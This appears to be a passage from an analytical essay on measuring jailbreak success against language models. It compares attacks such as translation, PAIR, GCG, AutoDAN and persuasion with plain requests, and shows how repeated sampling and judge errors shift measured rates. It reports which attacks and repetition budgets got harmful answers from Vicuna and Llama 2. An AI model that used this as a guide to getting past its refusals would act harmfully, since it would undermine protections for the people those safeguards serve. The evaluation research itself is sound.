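The rubric's score is (1 − r) × (s + v − 2)/8, where r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and s and v are ratings from 1 to 5 for specificity and convincingness. A response counts as harmful if it scores above 0.5, so it must not be a refusal and its two ratings must add up to at least 7 out of 10.

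The paper gives totals for each attack, not results for each request. As with the two accuracies earlier, these totals limit how many requests can contradict the hypothesis. The table shows the limits for Vicuna under the rubric.

| Method | Responses per request | Harmful answers, out of 50 | Requests that contradict the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1 | 12 | |
| Translation into low-resource languages | 4 | 3 | 9 to 12 |
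| DeepInception | 1 | 16 | 0 to 12 |
| PAIR | up to 9 | 17 | 0 to 12 |
| GCG | 1 | 17 | 0 to 12 |
| In-context attack | 1 | 22 | 0 to 12 |
| AutoDAN | 1 | 32 | 0 to 12 |
| Rewriting | up to 25 | 32 | 0 to 12 |
| Persuasion | 5 | 50 | 0 |

Vicuna gave harmful answers to 12 of the plain requests and to 3 of the requests translated into languages with little training data. Even if all 3 were among the 12, at least 9 requests got a harmful answer only when they were not translated. A tester who tried only the translated requests would have concluded that Vicuna gives harmful answers 6% of the time, although it does so 24% of the time when asked directly.

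Translation also had an advantage, because it had four tries per request and the plain version had one. Chance is unlikely to explain why more requests worked plainly. If all 3 requests that worked in translation were among the 12 that worked plainly, the split between plain-only and translation-only successes was 9–0, and McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of 0.004. If none were, the split was 12–3 and the p-value is 0.035. But with a Bonferroni correction for eight attacks, only the 9–0 split would remain significant. The researchers did not repeat the whole experiment, and they don't claim statistical significance for any of their differences.

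Across all models and judges, the study allows 72 comparisons between an attack and the plain baseline. In 40 of them, no plain request obtained a harmful answer, so nothing could contradict the hypothesis. In four others, the attack worked on every request, so there could be no contradictions either. Of the remaining 28, three must contain contradictions. Besides translation on Vicuna, these are DeepInception on Vicuna under the classifier (at least two requests) and the in-context attack on Qwen3 under keyword matching (at least three). The other 25 may or may not contain any.

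### When the judge decides the result

The evidence from translation depends heavily on the judge. These are the results for Vicuna under all three:

| Judge | Plain request | Translation | Requests that contradict the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 15 | 50 | 0 |
| Classifier | 2 | 40 | 0 to 2 |
| Rubric | 12 | 3 | 9 to 12 |

With keyword matching, translation looks like a perfect attack, and the hypothesis holds for every request. The researchers read the 50 translated-condition responses that a scoring model had selected for the classifier and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. For example, when asked for a letter with false accusations to someone's employer, Vicuna returned a garbled restatement of the request, probably because it treated the prompt as a translation task. Such responses pass the keyword test because they contain no refusal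 phrase, but they don't help the attacker.

The count of at least nine contradictions depends on which responses the rubric's judge scored. According to the paper, the judge scored all four translated attempts for each request and kept the highest score. But the student thesis behind the study doesn't fully specify which responses each judge received. If the rubric's judge received only one response per request, it could have missed a harmful answer among the other three, and the true number of contradictions might be lower. The researchers also translated the responses back into English before judging them, which could make a specific answer seem vague.

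Averaged over the eight attacks and three models, the rubric counted 26.8% of requests as successful, compared with 20.0% for the stricter classifier and 68.3% for keyword matching. No one has checked the rubric's accuracy in this setting. Under the persuasion attack, Vicuna received the maximum rubric score on all 50 requests. Qwen3-30B both wrote the persuasive prompts and judged the responses, so an independent judge should check that result.

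A response that gives no help counts as safe, so the translated requests are real contradictions if the judge is right, but they don't show that the model recognised the danger. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) similarly notes that a low rate of harmful answers to requests written in a cipher may mean that the model could not decode the request or carry out the task. The scoring program also decodes every response, whether or not the model used the cipher, so a harmful answer in ordinary English would become gibberish and count as safe.

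An attack can also get a model to answer but make the answer worse. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) tested this with models trained to refuse harmless questions whose answers are easy to check, such as school maths problems. PAIR, one of the attacks in the Oldenburg study, lowered accuracy on the maths problems by up to 91%, while some other attacks did not lower it at all. The paper found no clear link between how often an attack got past the refusal and how much it lowered accuracy.

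The scoring method matters if "harmful" means correct enough to use. Suppose a model gives correct instructions when asked plainly and wrong ones under attack. Keyword matching would record a harmful answer both times, while a judge that checked the facts would record a contradiction. The Oldenburg rubric rates only how specific and convincing an answer is, so it could miss the contradiction.

### One plain try or a hundred

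Whether a request "succeeds when asked plainly" also depends on how often someone asks, just as the result under attack depends on the attack budget. If p is now the probability of a harmful answer on each independent try, the probability of at least one in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K

The Oldenburg researchers tested the effect of repetition by sending Llama 2 each of the 50 unchanged requests 100 times, at a temperature of 0.8. With a single try, none of the requests had received a harmful answer according to any judge. With 100 tries, the share that received at least one harmful answer was 100% by keyword matching, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the rubric. Some of the responses that passed the keyword test were incoherent text containing words from the request. One of the researchers also read the responses and, without formal criteria, estimated the real figure at roughly 42%.

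The results for one try and 100 tries are compatible. If every request had a 0.7% chance of producing a harmful answer per try, about half would produce at least one in 100 tries, and trying all 50 requests once would produce none 70% of the time. The researchers suggest that safety training may have made harmful answers rare without ruling them out. They leave open how much of the increase comes instead from incoherent responses that the judge mistakes for harmful ones.

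The number of plain tries can determine whether the results contradict the hypothesis. With one plain try, Llama 2 gave no harmful answers, so no attack could produce a contradiction. With 100 tries, 25 requests got answers rated harmful under the rubric. DeepInception, the most successful attack on Llama 2, worked on only 15 requests with one response each, so at least 10 of the 25 would contradict the hypothesis. Three other attacks worked on none, so all 25 would contradict it. The model and the attacks are the same in both comparisons, but the second gives the plain requests far more chances.

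The next table shows the effect for one request that gets a harmful answer 1% of the time without an attack and 5% of the time under attack. The hypothesis holds for this request in terms of probabilities, because the attack makes a harmful answer more likely.

| Plain tries | Attacked tries | Chance of a contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.08% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.95% |
| 50 | 50 | 3.0% |
| 50 | 1 | 37.5% |

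A study that compares one try without an attack to the best of many tries with an attack is like the first row, so it will rarely find a contradiction. Using the same number of tries for both is fairer, although chance still produces some contradictions.

### Two quantities with the same name

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that success in one try and success in any of K tries are different quantities, even though researchers call both "attack success rate". A one-try rate estimates the probability that a single response to a randomly chosen request is harmful, while a K-try rate estimates the probability that at least one of K responses is. Researchers should therefore check whether two rates estimate the same probability before comparing them.

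They liken the mistake to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. More patients would make both figures more precise, but the comparison would still be unfair. They call this first requirement conceptual coherence. The second, measurement validity, is that the requests and the judge must measure what the researcher intends. A test can meet either requirement and fail the other.

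Both rates are valid. The one-try rate describes what happens when a user asks once, and the any-of-K rate describes what a persistent attacker can obtain. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, also argue for keeping them separate. They point out that many simple tries may take an attacker fewer resources than one carefully prepared prompt, but that a provider can more easily notice a stream of nearly identical requests.

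The hypothesis therefore has two versions. In the one-try version, a request that is safe in one attacked try is also safe in one plain try. In the any-of-K version, a request that stays safe through K attacked tries also stays safe through K plain ones. If, on every request, each attacked try is at least as likely to produce a harmful answer as each plain try, then K attacked tries are at least as likely to produce one as K plain tries. But the result of one attacked try is weak evidence about 100 plain tries.

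### Why the average rate is not enough

Requests usually differ in p, so putting a model's average one-try rate into the formula gives too high a figure for K tries.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, allow for these differences by assuming that p follows a beta distribution across requests, with parameters α and β. For large K, the share of requests with at least one harmful answer is then approximately

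1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × K^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-whole numbers. A small α means that many requests have a very low p, so the rate rises slowly as K grows. One of their simulations uses α = 0.4 and β = 4, for an average p of about 9%. The table compares this distribution with one in which every request has the same p.

| Tries | Same p for every request | Beta distribution |
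|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 61% | 41% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 74% |

Feng and colleagues estimate α and β by counting how many tries succeed for each request and choosing the values that make those counts most likely. Using 100 tries per request, their best method predicted success rates at 1,000 tries with an average error of less than two percentage points, compared with about 12 for a simpler method. A tester could use the same approach to estimate a large plain baseline without running it in full.

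Differences between requests can also reverse a comparison as the number of tries grows. Against GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues found that one attack was less successful than another with a single try but overtook it by 15 tries. A plain request could overtake an attack in the same way. Suppose an attack always works on 30 of 100 requests and never on the other 70, while each plain request works 5% of the time. With one try each, the attack succeeds on 30 requests and the plain versions succeed on about 5. With ten tries, the attack still succeeds on 30, but the plain versions succeed on about 40, and the expected number of contradictions rises from 3.5 to 28. The hypothesis is false for those 70 requests even with one try, but the one-try averages don't show this.

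The Oldenburg study shows how hard such comparisons are without a matched baseline. On Vicuna, DeepInception's success rate under the rubric rose from 32% with one response to 66% with five. If all requests had been equally likely to work, it should have reached about 85%. Plain requests worked 24% of the time with one try. With five tries, their expected rate could be anywhere from 24%, if the same requests succeed every time and the rest never do, to 75%, if all are equally likely to work. The study did not run that baseline, so we cannot tell whether five DeepInception responses do better than asking plainly five times.

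The researchers also cut the rewriting attack from five searches to one, with up to five rounds. Its success rate fell from 64% to 16%, or 8 requests, which is fewer than the 12 that worked with one plain try. At least four requests must contradict the hypothesis under the reduced settings, whereas the original results could have included none, but a difference of four could easily be due to chance.

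*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) also shows that a model's response to the same plain request can vary between runs. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, running each request 20 times across four temperatures. A judge sorted the responses into refusals, partial answers and full compliance. Between 18% and 28% of requests, depending on the model, received responses in more than one category. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single run matched the most common category 92.5% of the time, so a baseline of one run would misclassify about one request in 13.

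The risk was concentrated in relatively few requests. In 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and request (13%), the model complied fully at least once in 20 runs. For half of those, the expected number of tries before a harmful answer was two or fewer. Requests that work once in several hundred tries would mostly be missing from this group.

Some of this variation reflects unclear standards. Requests about copyrighted material were by far the least stable, probably because it is unclear whether answering them is harmful. The amount of variation also depends on how partial answers are counted. Across the four models, an average of 24.9% of requests changed category when partial answers had their own category, 17.8% when they counted as compliance, and 11.4% when they counted as refusals. A tester should choose one rule for counting partial answers in both conditions before looking at the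 results, because an attack that makes answers more hesitant could otherwise create or remove contradictions.

### Judge errors that differ between conditions

Extra tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly labels 0.7% of safe responses as harmful, and its errors are independent, about half of all requests will seem to succeed within 100 tries even if the model never gives a harmful answer. That would match the 50% result for Llama 2 under the rubric. The manual estimate of 42% suggests that most of those successes were real, but it is informal. Beyer and colleagues recommend that studies with many tries account for the judge's false alarms and check apparent successes by hand.

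Equal budgets don't solve the problem if the judge makes different errors in the two conditions. Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula

expected measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where α is now the true rate of harmful answers, TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge detects, and FPR is the share of safe responses that it wrongly labels as harmful. In their example, two models both give harmful answers half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. Yet the measured rates are 60% and 46%. These figures imply that the judge detects 90% of harmful answers from one model and 76% from the other, with false alarm rates of 30% and 16%.

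The same can happen with one model under two conditions. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to the same half of the requests with and without the attack, so no request contradicts the hypothesis. Suppose also that the judge has the first pair of error rates on plain responses and the second pair on attacked ones, and that its errors are independent. Then about 23% of requests, or about 12 in a test of 50, will still appear to contradict the hypothesis.

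Such differences are common enough to matter. Beyer and colleagues compared two widely used judges on more than five million responses and found that the success rates the judges measured differed by up to 25% for particular attacks. They recommend checking about 100 responses by hand for each new attack or defence.
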